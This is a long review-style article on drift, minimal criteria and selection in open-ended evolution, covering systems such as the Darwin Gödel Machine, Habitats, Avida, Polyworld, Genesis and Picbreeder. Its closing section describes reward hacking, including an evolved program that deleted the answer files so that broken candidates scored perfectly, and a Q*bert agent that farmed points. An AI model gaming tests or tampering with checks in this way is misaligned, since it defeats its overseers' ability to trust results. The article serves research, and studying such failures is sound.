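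But the last row is evidence against drift. That version keeps one agent and replaces it with its child whenever the child can still edit code, even if the child solves fewer problems. This is drift under a minimal criterion in a population of one. It barely improved on SWE-bench and made no progress on Polyglot, even though each mutation was an attempt to fix an observed failure. The label "without open-ended exploration" obscures the drift, because this version removes the archive and also stops scores from influencing which agent comes next.

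A more informative test would keep the archive but give every agent in it the same chance of being selected. This would separate the benefit of keeping old designs from the benefit of preferring good ones. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a test.

Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead over the greedy version there is probably not due to chance. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat this stability test on SWE-bench, where one run costs about $22,000. They describe the archive as diverse, but all these figures measure performance, so the comparison doesn't show which version produced the most varied agents.

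Some later systems were designed to rank agents better. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides evolution with a measure for a whole clade, meaning an agent together with its descendants. This addresses the complaint that a design's own score is a poor guide to what it can lead to, but the search still relies on scores. HyperAgents, one of the systems that sometimes did worse than a random choice in *Beneath the Surface*, instead makes the procedure for modifying agents open to modification, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

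### Habitats and its survival rule

In Habitats, released in November 2026, the evolving candidates are objectives. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, have a language model write reward functions as short programs, and train a separate agent on each. The program then tests every agent on every reward function. A pair consisting of a reward function and its agent survives if it meets two conditions:

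1. No other agent in the population scores higher on that reward function.
2. The agent scores higher on it than one that acts at random.

Suppose a simulated animal has three objectives.

| Agent trained for | Score for running forward | Score for running backward | Score for jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running forward | 90 | 10 | 60 |
| Running backward | 20 | 70 | 15 |
| Jumping | 30 | 20 | 50 |
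| Random actions | 10 | 5 | 8 |

The first two pairs survive, but the jumping pair does not, because the forward runner jumps better than the agent trained to jump. The rule doesn't depend on whether jumping is a worthwhile goal, and it doesn't rank the surviving pairs.

This is a pass-or-fail rule, but the standard depends on who else is in the population. It also penalises crowding, because when two reward functions reward nearly the same behaviour, the better of their two agents will tend to win on both, and only one pair will survive. A versatile agent can displace several specialists at once. In a card-playing environment, an agent trained on arithmetic patterns beat the specialists on several other objectives and displaced them, which temporarily made the population less diverse.

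New reward functions come from two separately prompted roles. A Planner sees the survivors, all the test scores and a measure of the population's diversity. It chooses up to three parents for each new function, or none, and writes an instruction such as a request for a fast backward gallop. A Mutator turns the instruction into code. The researchers compared this with two simpler methods that keep the same survival rule:

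- Direct Mutation takes the survivors in turn and asks the model for a variation on each, without any particular direction.
- Independent Generation asks for new reward functions without showing the model any parents.

The diversity measure compares the agents' patterns of scores. After rescaling each column of the test table to run from 0 to 1, it treats each agent's row as a list of numbers and calculates

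$$1 - \frac{f_i \cdot f_j}{\lVert f_i \rVert\,\lVert f_j \rVert}$$

for every pair of agents. The average over all pairs is the population's diversity. It is 0 if all the agents do well and badly at the same things, and about 0.66 for the three animals in the example. This is diversity within a run, measured through behaviour.

| Environment | Habitats | Direct Mutation | Independent Generation |
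|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| One-legged hopper | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Two-legged cheetah | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The figures describe the final populations, averaged over three runs. Overall, Habitats was 1.8 times as diverse as Direct Mutation and 2.5 times as diverse as Independent Generation. It had the highest diversity in all four environments, though some results varied widely between runs. In the card game, for example, Direct Mutation's diversity averaged 0.39, with a standard deviation of 0.27.

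The Planner had an advantage on this measure because it had access to the diversity score and was instructed to try radical changes when agents were doing well but diversity was low. Each method's agents also face that method's own reward functions, so the scores are not directly comparable. Habitats also scored higher in three environments on a separate count of distinct behaviours that clearly beat random action, but Direct Mutation found more of them on the cart and pole over the whole run.

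Bolouri and colleagues therefore added an outside test. They took 15 agents from each final population in the card game and trained a controller to switch between them on ten new tasks. After 10,000 practice games, the controller using agents from Habitats had a win rate of 62% against agents trained from scratch for twice as long, counting ties as half a win. The win rates for Direct Mutation and Independent Generation were 53% and 47%. Habitats led Direct Mutation by only nine percentage points, so the evidence that its extra variety is useful is weaker than the evidence that it exists.

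### When a language model supplies the mutations

Direct Mutation is the closest of these methods to drift under a criterion. Survivors take turns as parents, and the model isn't told what to change. It produced a much less varied population than the Planner did, even though the survival rule discouraged duplicates and the model was told not to repeat recent reward functions.

The low diversity of Independent Generation is more surprising, since independently generated designs were the most varied in the study of evolving robot bodies. Here they were no more varied than Direct Mutation's in two environments and less varied in the other two, probably because a language model asked the same question repeatedly tends to return to the same few ideas, much as it did in Gurkan and colleagues' chains of mutations.

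A small change to the Wright-Fisher model shows how much such a habit could matter. Suppose each mutation also moves a trait a fraction $c$ of the way towards a value that the model prefers. The variance between independent runs then follows

$$B(t+1) = (1-c)^2 B(t) + V_m,$$

so it no longer grows without limit but levels off at

$$B = \frac{V_m}{1-(1-c)^2}.$$

With the earlier mutation variance of 0.01 and a pull of 5%, the variance between runs levels off at about 0.10, whereas under plain drift it reaches 100 after 10,000 generations. The variance within a population of 100 falls from 1 to about 0.09. Even a weak preference in the source of mutations can therefore stop separate runs from moving apart.

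Variation from a language model is therefore undirected only in the sense that the experimenter gives no direction, because the model's training still supplies one. A better model may produce a wider range of ideas, or may just follow the Planner's instructions more imaginatively. When Bolouri and colleagues used Gemini 4 Argon for both roles in the card game, they reported a diversity of 0.80, 62% higher than with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 110% higher than with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. The first comparison implies a score of about 0.49 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but their main experiment gives 0.67 for the same model and game, so results may vary considerably between repeated experiments.

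Habitats provides good evidence that a criterion works better with active spreading than without it, at least when a language model writes the mutations. It doesn't compare equal treatment with fitness-based search, because none of its three methods gives more offspring to higher scorers as a fixed rule. The Planner also changes two things at once, by choosing the parents and deciding what to do with them. A test that combined randomly chosen parents with the Planner's instructions would show which of the two produces the variety.

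## Artificial worlds with no programmed fitness function

Habitats still depends on a survival rule that its developers wrote. Some artificial worlds have no separate test. A creature reproduces if it can copy itself or gather enough energy, and dies if it can't. Since no program scores the creatures, researchers often describe these worlds as having no fitness function. But creatures that meet the criterion sooner or more often leave more offspring, so they still compete rather than simply drift under a criterion.

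### How competition returns

Tierra and a later system, Avida, contain short computer programs that copy their own code. Suppose one kind of program copies itself in 300 steps and another in 270. After 2,700 steps, the slower kind has doubled nine times and the faster kind ten times, so the ratio of fast to slow programs has doubled. If the faster kind starts as one program in 1,000, it outnumbers the slower kind by about 1,000 to 1 after 20 such periods, or 200 of its generations, even though both kinds meet the criterion.

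Avida also rewards particular abilities. LaBar and Adami (2016), in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, estimate a program's fitness as

$$w \approx \frac{\text{merit}}{\text{replication time}},$$

where merit determines its share of the computer's processing time. In their version, a program's line doubles its merit by learning the logical operation NOT, and multiplies it by 32 by learning to test whether two bits are equal. Avida never uses a fitness score to choose parents, but these rewards favour certain abilities as strongly as a score would.

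A world with no programmed fitness function can still have what Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, calls an implicit fitness function. Suppose any creature that reaches a certain energy level may have one child. If creatures can gain energy only by covering a lot of ground, the world selects for speed, just as a programmed fitness function that rewarded speed would. Miconi argues that such a world becomes more interesting when a creature's success depends on what the others are like, because each new kind of creature then changes what it takes to succeed.

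A world with no programmed fitness function can still produce little variety within a run. In Miconi's Evosphere, jointed creatures live on the surface of a small sphere and lose energy over time and when others hit them. If a creature runs out of energy without being killed by another, the program replaces it with a child of randomly chosen parents. If another creature kills it, a mutated copy of the killer takes its place. Each run tended to converge on one superior body type, such as a worm or a two-armed crawler. The body type varied from run to run, as one would expect from selection on a fitness landscape with several peaks.

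Pichler (2009), in *Natural Selection, Adaptive Evolution and Diversity in Computational Ecosystems*, found that the diversity of behaviour in one artificial ecosystem was sensitive to the reproduction rule but hardly changed with environmental conditions. Tying reproduction closely to survival could close off evolutionary paths, and separating the two could open more. "Survive and reproduce" therefore covers several possible criteria, which can give different results.

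### Comparing a world with a drifting copy of itself

Without a fitness score, researchers cannot easily tell whether a trait spread because it was useful or by chance. To help separate the two, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard ran a neutral shadow, a second population in which births and deaths happen at the same moments as in the real one but to randomly chosen individuals. The shadow shows what drift with no criterion would do at the same population size.

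Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, used this approach to compare artificial worlds with life on Earth. The statistics track components, which may be genes, whole genomes or species. If $D$ components exist at time $t$ and component $i$ has existed for $a_i$ steps, the total activity and the new activity are

$$A_{cum}(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} a_i(t), \qquad A_{new}(t) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{a_0 \le a_i \le a_1} a_i(t).$$

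The shadow determines the age $a_0$, beyond which a component is unlikely to have lasted by luck. The upper limit $a_1$ restricts the second sum to components that have only recently passed $a_0$.

Suppose a world has four components aged 5, 40, 55 and 300, and components in its shadow rarely last more than 50 steps. The total activity is 400, an average of 100 per component. With $a_0 = 50$ and $a_1 = 60$, only the third component counts as new, so the new activity is 55/4, or about 14.

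Evolution counts as unbounded if total activity grows at least in proportion to time and new activity stays positive. The second condition is needed because total activity would rise even in a frozen world, as the same components got older.

*An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that the fossil record meets the standard for unbounded evolution, but Tierra and Echo, another artificial ecosystem, do not. Taylor recalls that Tierra produced complex and diverse programs at first, then no further significant innovations. This disappointment helped start research on open-ended evolution.

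Geb, a two-dimensional world of interacting agents, was the first artificial system to pass the ALife test. Its developer, Channon, then looked for weaknesses in the test and found two, described in *Passing the ALife test* (2001). The more serious one concerned how the test uses the shadow to correct for chance. Channon changed the correction, and *Improving and still passing the ALife test* reports that Geb still passed. Pichler's ecosystem also reached the unbounded class, but *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (Channon, 2019) describes Geb as the only system to have done so under the stricter version of the test.

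Geb's result means that new components kept appearing and lasting longer than chance would explain, but it doesn't show that they were useful. Miconi demonstrated that such a result can occur without adaptation, using two populations of 100 in which fitness was not inherited. In one, a randomly chosen, changing half of the population was five times as likely to survive and reproduce. In the other, each individual received a random fitness at birth. Both populations showed much more activity than their shadows, and their longest-lasting genomes survived about ten times as long, although neither population was adapting.

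Miconi proposed a different test for natural selection, which measures whether parents with many grandchildren tend to have children who also have many grandchildren. In Evosphere, this correlation stayed near zero until creatures evolved persistent, rhythmic movement. It then rose suddenly, at the same time as the number of killings.

Another weakness is that a component may gain activity just by persisting. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), which studies patterns in a relative of the Game of Life, therefore adds a measure in which a component gains activity only while its share of the population is growing.

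None of these measures can show whether drift produces more variety than selection. The Bedau-Packard test treats drift as the zero point, so a drifting population will fail it however varied it becomes. Researchers can learn more by measuring diversity in both the original population and its shadow and comparing the two directly.

### Passive and driven trends

Biologists have a similar problem explaining why the most complex organisms have become more complex over the history of life. The palaeontologist Daniel McShea distinguishes driven trends, in which selection favours complexity, from passive ones, in which complexity spreads by drift away from a lower limit. John Maynard Smith called passive accounts like Gould's the "obvious and uninteresting explanation".

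Passive and driven trends can coexist at different scales. Selection might make some lineages more complex and others simpler, as when cave animals lose their eyes. If these changes cancel out on average, complexity across the whole tree of life will appear to drift even though selection drives every branch. *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns, 2011) therefore suggests that Gould may be right about life as a whole, while Richard Dawkins, who argued for driven trends, is right about small groups of related species.

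Miconi also thinks that the rise in maximum complexity is passive overall, but that selection plays an important part in it. Selection preserves complex designs that work, and these can serve as stepping stones to others. But if the intermediate designs stop being successful before anything better evolves from them, selection removes them and may halt the growth of complexity.

### Polyworld with selection switched off

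Yaeger and colleagues tested this in Polyworld, where agents with neural networks look for food, fight and mate. They ran the world normally and recorded when each birth and death occurred. Then they restarted it from the same initial state in "lockstep mode". Whenever a birth had occurred in the first run, two randomly chosen agents had a child, and for each death, a random agent died. They made ten pairs of runs, with each run lasting 30,000 time steps, or about 400 generations.

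They measured the complexity of each agent's neural activity as

$$C(X) = H(X) - \sum_i H(x_i \mid X - x_i).$$

$H(X)$ is the unpredictability of the whole network, in bits. Each term in the sum is the unpredictability that remains in neuron $x_i$ when we know what all the others are doing. Suppose each of three neurons is on half the time:

| How the neurons behave | $H(X)$ | Sum | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
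| All independent | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| All identical | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two independent; the third is on when exactly one of them is on | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The measure is therefore highest when neurons do different things but still depend on one another.

Complexity grew faster under selection than under drift for about the first 4,000 steps. The first agents could not reproduce well enough to sustain the population, so selection favoured changes that made them more capable. Complexity then levelled off in the selected runs but kept rising in the drifting runs, which were ahead by about step 7,000. The drifting runs stayed significantly higher from about step 8,000 to the end, at roughly 0.33 against 0.275.

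Yaeger and colleagues attribute the early plateau to selection for stability. Once agents could live well enough, most changes to their brains did more harm than good. Seven of the ten runs with selection stayed near the plateau. In the other three, complexity jumped late in the run to about the level reached by drift, apparently because a new or improved behaviour had spread.

The higher complexity under drift results more from the genetic code than from any creative power of drift. Mutation eventually leaves about half the bits in a genome on and half off, and networks built from such genomes typically have a complexity of 0.33. Drift increased complexity because the runs started with nearly the simplest possible brains, and it would probably have reduced it if they had started with very complex ones. The extra complexity gave the drifting agents no advantage, since they could reproduce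 without finding food. When the researchers rewarded complexity directly, it reached about 0.9, but the agents only spun around.

The experiment is also one of the few that directly compare variety with and without selection. Genomes were much less uniform in the drifting populations. In the sample runs that Yaeger and colleagues plotted, neural complexity also varied widely under drift but clustered around one level under selection. Both results agree with the prediction that selection makes a single population more uniform.

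The comparison still only partly supports minimal criteria, because lockstep mode is drift in which agents don't have to meet any criterion. It also covers genomes and neural activity, not the agents' behavior. A closer test would choose parents at random from the agents that managed to feed themselves.

### Small populations in Avida

Making the population smaller also strengthens drift, without switching selection off. A mutation behaves almost neutrally if its effect on fitness is much smaller than $1/N$, where $N$ is the population size. In a population of 10, chance can easily outweigh a disadvantage of 1%, but in a population of 10,000, selection will nearly always remove such a mutation.

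LaBar and Adami evolved 100 populations at each of several sizes for 250,000 generations, starting from a program of only 15 instructions. They then counted how many of nine rewarded logical operations the fittest program in each surviving population could perform.

| Population size | Median number of operations | Populations that died out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 47 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
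| 10,000 | 1 | 0 |

The smallest and largest populations evolved genomes of similar length, with medians of 35 and 36 instructions, but for different reasons. Small populations accumulated slightly harmful insertions, which later mutations could make useful. Large populations produced enough mutations to find rare insertions that helped immediately. Populations of intermediate size had less of either advantage.

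This is good evidence that tolerating slightly worse designs can lead to new abilities, as the stepping-stone argument predicts. But drift did not produce these abilities alone, since selection strongly favored them once they appeared. The median of 4 excludes the 47 populations that died out. If these were counted as having no abilities, the median for all 100 would lie between the third- and fourth-lowest counts among the 53 survivors.

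Longer genomes also mutate more, because each instruction can change when it is copied. When LaBar and Adami held the mutation rate per genome constant, no population of 10 individuals died out, and the median number of operations fell from 4 to 2. When they made deletions nine times as common as insertions, one population of 10 individuals died out, but the small populations lost their advantage completely. The benefit of drift therefore depended on mutations adding enough extra code.

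The study measured the abilities of the best program in each population, not how varied the programs were. Avida's basic set-up doesn't promote variety. *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, which uses a population of 3,600 in a single niche, assumes that one species will eventually dominate.

### A world that never resets

Most evolutionary experiments reset the environment before testing each generation. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) let thousands of agents live on one grid that is never reset, where food grows back faster next to other food. An agent that eats everything around it therefore leaves less food for itself and others later.

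An agent has a child after keeping its energy above a threshold for a set time, and dies after spending too long below it or on reaching a maximum age. Hamon and colleagues compare this to a minimal criterion. Extra energy above the threshold brings no direct benefit, but an agent that stays above it for longer can reproduce repeatedly. If the required time is 20 steps, an agent that stays above the threshold for 100 steps may have five children, and one that does so for 40 may have two, so selection still favours the better forager even though both agents meet the criterion.

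Food and population sizes rose and fell together, and in three of the five runs the system collapsed. In one of the two surviving runs, agents that travelled in straight lines and ate whatever they came across coexisted with agents that stayed near patches of food and let them regrow. In the other, nearly all the agents were travellers, apart from brief periods.

The difference may come from how the agents changed the landscape. The first world kept some large patches of food, which could support agents that stayed in one place. In the second, the population had eaten almost all the patches, so only agents that travelled could do well. A population can therefore create or destroy the niches that its diversity depends on.

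Hamon and colleagues later tested 50 agents from the first world, each alone in small areas with different amounts of food. Nine of them ate more greedily when food was scarce and held back when it was plentiful, which is impressive for agents that never received a reward. But the researchers did not run a version with fitness-based search, so they did not test their suggestion that a minimal criterion can preserve more variety.

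### Does Hintze's model show open-ended evolution?

Hintze's (2019) model, in which agents score more for visiting squares that few others visit, seems to do better by the usual measures. Hintze measured complexity as the size of each genome after compression with a standard file-compression program. To measure diversity between runs, Hintze took one random genome from each run and counted the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into another. Both measures grew exponentially.

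Both measures can rise without selection. A longer random string of left, right and forward instructions takes up more space when compressed, and two long random strings differ in more places than two short ones. If mutations tend to lengthen genomes, or if genomes start very short, drift alone could raise both measures. A neutral shadow would show how much of the rise came from rewarding rarely visited squares.

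Hintze concludes that researchers should define complexity and diversity better instead of pursuing open-endedness for its own sake. Taylor replies that reaching a certain level of complexity and continuing to innovate are separate goals, and calls the model's limited kind of novelty exploratory, in contrast to novelties that open up new possibilities.

### Genesis and the removal of fitness

Genesis, a platform by Anushka Sharma, is a recent attempt to remove fitness completely. Its 512 agents live on a grid of reacting chemicals, where they can move, secrete or stay idle. In the first experiment, agents were scored on acquiring energy, and Sharma reduced the weight of this score to zero over 2,000 generations. She ran each population for 10,000 generations in total.

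*Genesis* reports that 7 of 12 runs remained active. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four fifths. Complexity levelled off between 140 and 155 in every successful run, so although Genesis kept evolving by its own measure, its evolution was not open-ended.

Sharma argues in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* that the cost of maintaining a genome is not a fitness function. The basic cost rises with genome length to the power of 1.5, so a genome four times as long has eight times the basic cost. The program rejects any child whose cost is too high but doesn't otherwise favor low costs. This part of the argument is sound, since the rule is a minimal criterion.

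The rest of the system is harder to describe as fitness-free. Genesis selects survivors by Pareto dominance on energy efficiency, resource acquisition and stable interactions. Suppose agent A scores 5, 4 and 3 on these measures, B scores 4, 4 and 2, and C scores 2, 6 and 3. A dominates B because it scores at least as high on every measure and higher on two, while neither A nor C dominates the other. Genesis doesn't combine the measures into one number, but it still favors A over B for performing better. Designers also chose the measures, even if those measures describe the agents' internal state.

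Genesis also spreads the population out by cutting back dominant lineages and reintroducing unusual genomes from an archive when novelty falls too low. It also adjusts how strict the constraints are, aiming to keep 70% to 90% of the population viable. (As printed, the formula tightens the constraints when too few agents are viable, which is presumably a sign error.) When Sharma removed either the archive system or the adjustment, the failure rate rose from 42% to over 90%. These results support combining criteria with ranking and measures that spread the population out. They give no reason to expect drift under a fixed criterion to work as well.

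A more basic problem is that an archive can raise the activity measure by returning old genomes to the population, which preserves edits that would otherwise have disappeared. The papers define the measure as the fraction of genome edits that last more than 500 generations, and count a run as active if the fraction is at least 0.1. Under drift without an archive, only about one new edit in 200 would last that long in a population of 512.

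In an online account of the work, Sharma gives the final value as 245 for Genesis, 74.2 for random search, 34 for MAP-Elites, 3.1 for novelty search and 0.5 for fixed constraints. A fraction cannot exceed 1, so most of these figures must measure something else, perhaps a count of edits. If the threshold of 0.1 applied to them, all four comparison methods would count as active too. So it is unclear what the seven successful runs achieved, or how much they outperformed the alternatives.

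Sharma's second experiment, which has a better control, tested whether complexity would rise if agents could change their surroundings by secreting a lasting chemical. In ten runs the secretion worked normally. In ten sham runs secreting used the same amount of energy, but the program didn't add the chemical to the grid. After 50,000 generations, complexity had not grown in either group, and the complexity of the agents' action sequences was 0.068 in both.

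The sham runs separate the effect of the chemical from the effect of producing it, so this is a useful negative result. It may not apply to environmental change in general, though. The papers list two other chemicals and the agent's own energy among the things an agent can sense, but not the secreted chemical. If agents could not detect it, they could not respond to it.

Later versions of Genesis let neural networks grow, and they group agents into species to protect new structures. In one run, the networks grew from about 52 to 467 nodes in 5,000 generations while their environments also evolved. Sharma removed connections and found that performance stayed stable until 80% were gone, and concluded that the network spreads its functions widely. This could also mean that much of the growth was surplus, as it might be under drift. A run limited to 52 nodes stagnated, which suggests that some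 of the extra structure was useful, but each of these results comes from a single random seed.

### Rewarding worlds for being different

PBT-NCA uses scores. *Evolving Many Worlds* (Berdica, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) uses it to evolve 30 small worlds where several neural networks compete for territory on a grid. The networks learn to occupy more space. Without intervention, such worlds often freeze, turn into noise or end up filled by a single network.

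To prevent this, the program gives each world the score

$$\mathcal{F}_i = \mathcal{N}_i + \mathcal{D}_i.$$

$\mathcal{N}_i$ is its novelty compared with an archive of past worlds, based on features such as how much territory each network holds and how quickly control changes. $\mathcal{D}_i$ measures how different it looks from the other current worlds, as measured by an image model. Every five rounds, mutated copies of worlds from the top quarter replace the bottom quarter.

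In worlds with seven networks, several coexisted in almost every frame. Their mix had an average entropy of about 2.3 bits, equivalent to about five equally common networks. Berdica and colleagues also observed spirals, travelling clusters and groups that sent out small colonies. In their comparisons, the original system with fixed settings produced noise, and randomly chosen settings produced some regular cycles. They don't give coexistence figures for either, so it isn't clear how much of the coexistence came from selecting for difference.

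Berdica and colleagues describe the method as actively penalising monocultures, which is much more direct than waiting for drift to spread a population out. But whether a monoculture is penalised depends on the other worlds, because the score has no separate term for diversity within a world. If 29 worlds were full of competing networks, a world dominated by one network could score highly for being unusual, at least until the archive contained enough similar worlds.

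## Unexpected behaviour with and without an objective

Advocates of minimal criteria promise surprise as well as variety, but a system can produce one without the other. A drifting population may vary in predictable ways, and a population selected for speed may produce something its designers did not expect. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations. This covers both unrequested new designs, such as a picture of a car that appears while someone is breeding pictures of faces, and unintended ways of scoring well, such as a robot that earns points for speed by falling over. The main evidence for dropping objectives concerns new designs.

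### Breeding pictures without a target

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images, chose one or more as parents and received a new set of mutated offspring. Visitors could publish the results, and others could breed them further. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley counts almost 10,000 images and over 1,000 users after seven years. The site set no goal, yet its users found images of butterflies, skulls, apples and dolphins.

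A small neural network draws each picture. For every point, it takes the horizontal position $x$, the vertical position $y$ and the distance from the centre, and outputs a brightness or colour. If a neuron computes a bell-shaped function of $x$, it gives the same output at $x = 3$ and $x = -3$, so a picture built on it tends to be symmetrical. The networks start small and evolve by NEAT.

Stanley was breeding an image that looked like an alien face when its eyes moved down and began to resemble wheels. After a little more breeding, it became an image of a car. According to Lehman and colleagues, this accident gave Stanley the idea for novelty search.

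Picbreeder shows that a search without a shared objective can keep producing pictures that people recognise and like. Its users compared 15 pictures and picked their favourites, which is a form of ranking rather than drift or a minimal criterion, even though their tastes differed and could change along the way.

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, tested how much this choice matters. They rebuilt the site and replaced its users with a vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text. They also ran a version that made every choice at random, which is drift with no criterion. The table shows how well the published images matched the names of 1,824 everyday objects, and how much the images varied in appearance and in meaning, judged from written captions. Higher scores are better on all three measures.

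| Who chooses | Match to objects | Spread in appearance | Spread in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Nobody (random) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model, with a quarter of selection steps random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Model given 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |

Random choice produced less recognisable and less varied pictures than people did. The model alone produced only slightly more variety than random choice, because it kept publishing near-copies of the same few images. Making a quarter of its selection steps random helped reduce this repetition, but adding more randomness made the pictures less recognisable.

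The last row overstates the variety. Between 10% and 20% of the images in archives with many personalities were dense, meaningless patterns, most of them grey. Earle and colleagues think these resemble adversarial images, which exploit quirks in how a model processes images. If so, the population could exploit the models' own preferences even though nobody had set an objective.

### Turning the pictures into objectives

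Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether Picbreeder's algorithm could find its own images again if each image became the objective. They chose six targets and replaced the human users with a fitness function. It compares the brightness of each pixel, and the differences between neighbouring pixels, with those of the target. If one of these features has value $c$ in the candidate and $t$ in the target, the difference counts as

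$$d(c,t) = 1 - e^{-5|c-t|}.$$

The error $E$ is the average of $d$ over all the features, and the fitness is $1 - E^2$. A run succeeded if its fitness exceeded 0.75, which means an error below 0.5. Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with a population of 150 instead of Picbreeder's 15. A full run therefore produced about 4.5 million pictures.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs, out of 20 | Average generations when successful | Connections, original | Connections, re-evolved |
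|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 57 | – |

The fitness function could guide a search when the problem was easy enough. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right network structure for the simplest target and left only the weights to evolve, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They attribute the failures to deception. The Eye's early ancestors look nothing like an eye, so a search that rewards resemblance rejects them, and a more accurate measure would score them even lower.

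This is good evidence that aiming directly at these pictures is a poor way to reach them. It is weaker evidence for searching without an aim, because Woolley and Stanley picked the targets after users had found them. A search without an aim can be likely to find some interesting picture and still be very unlikely to find any particular one chosen in advance. The Skull's line of descent took 74 generations of 15 pictures, or about 1,100 in total, but this count leaves out the breeding that led elsewhere.

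Woolley and Stanley accept that even a person would find it almost impossible to evolve the Skull again. They argue that we should instead judge a search by whether it keeps finding interesting things. This standard is reasonable, but their experiment did not apply it to random selection or a minimal criterion.

A search can also do much better while keeping its target. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, found that quality-diversity algorithms far outperformed ordinary objective-based search at matching pictures from user-driven evolution. These algorithms preserve many different designs, so objective-based search may struggle less because it has a target than because it discards designs that don't yet resemble it.

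Woolley and Stanley also argue that objectives damage the networks. The networks from successful runs had more connections than the originals, supposedly because each small gain in resemblance added another piece to a patchwork. But the final networks they show have between 15 and 34 connections whatever the target, and the failed attempts at the Butterfly and the Skull ended with far fewer connections than the originals. The extra connections in the simple pictures may therefore partly reflect the size that networks tend to reach in long runs of this algorithm.

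### The same picture from two different networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, examined the internal workings of two networks that draw the same skull. The first came from Picbreeder, and they rearranged it into layers without changing what it computes. To make the second, they gave a copy random weights and trained it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, until it drew a practically identical skull.

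Each neuron has a level of activity at every point of the picture, so its activity can be drawn as a picture too. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and the later layers build on it. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patches, and the two halves of the skull match only in the final output. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network can alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas in the trained network it distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the Picbreeder network's kind of representation "unified and factored" and the trained network's "fractured and entangled".

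The difference could affect how many useful surprises a design leads to. Mutating the Picbreeder network often produces another plausible face, while mutating the trained one usually produces a garbled image. But Kumar and colleagues compared the two routes for only three pictures, and the routes differ in more than the objective. Picbreeder's networks started simple and grew, and people may have favoured symmetry because they found it attractive. Kumar and colleagues discuss both possible explanations and do not claim that gradient descent always produces fractured networks.

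Two later studies obtained more orderly networks with a fixed target. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the Picbreeder network's wiring but retrained its other weights, and some of the symmetry returned. They also trained a densely connected network and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others, reducing it from 5,477 weights to 343. The remaining neurons showed clearer, more symmetrical patterns.

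Do and colleagues measured the effect by changing one weight at a time and using a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. Networks pruned by three standard methods scored zero, while networks pruned by the researchers' own method had some weights that could change without destroying the object. The benefit depended on having the right number of layers for each picture.

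Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a network both to draw the target and to make its internal activity easy for a second network to learn to compress. For the butterfly, this gave much more regular internal patterns than ordinary training. Lehman and Stanley co-wrote both this paper and the one by Kumar and colleagues, and the newer paper suggests that a good representation may not require an open-ended search. Designers can add a reward for internal structure, which an objective that rewards only the finished picture does not control.

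### Surprises produced by fitness functions

Search with an objective has also produced many surprises. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for stories of unexpected results in digital evolution and selected 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. Many describe what AI researchers now call reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Lehman and colleagues think the most common source of surprise in the field is probably this mismatch between what experimenters intend to select for and what they actually select for.

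In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could move over land and scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. When an upright tower of height $h$ metres tips over, its centre moves about $h/2$ metres sideways, giving an average speed of $h/20$ metres per second, so the score rises in proportion to height. Sims prevented this by letting creatures settle before the program began measuring their speed.

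Another case comes from software that evolves repairs to faulty programs. The fitness function compared each program's output with a correct answer stored in a file. One candidate deleted the answer files when it ran. With no answers left to compare against, the test gave perfect scores to that candidate and the others, although they were still broken.

A neural network trained to play the Atari game Q\*bert gives a clear example of reward hacking. Researchers at the University of Freiburg rewarded it for scoring points, and it found a sequence of moves that completed the first level without starting the next one. The platforms began to blink, and the agent kept collecting points while moving around with no apparent aim. This raised the best known score for such systems from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

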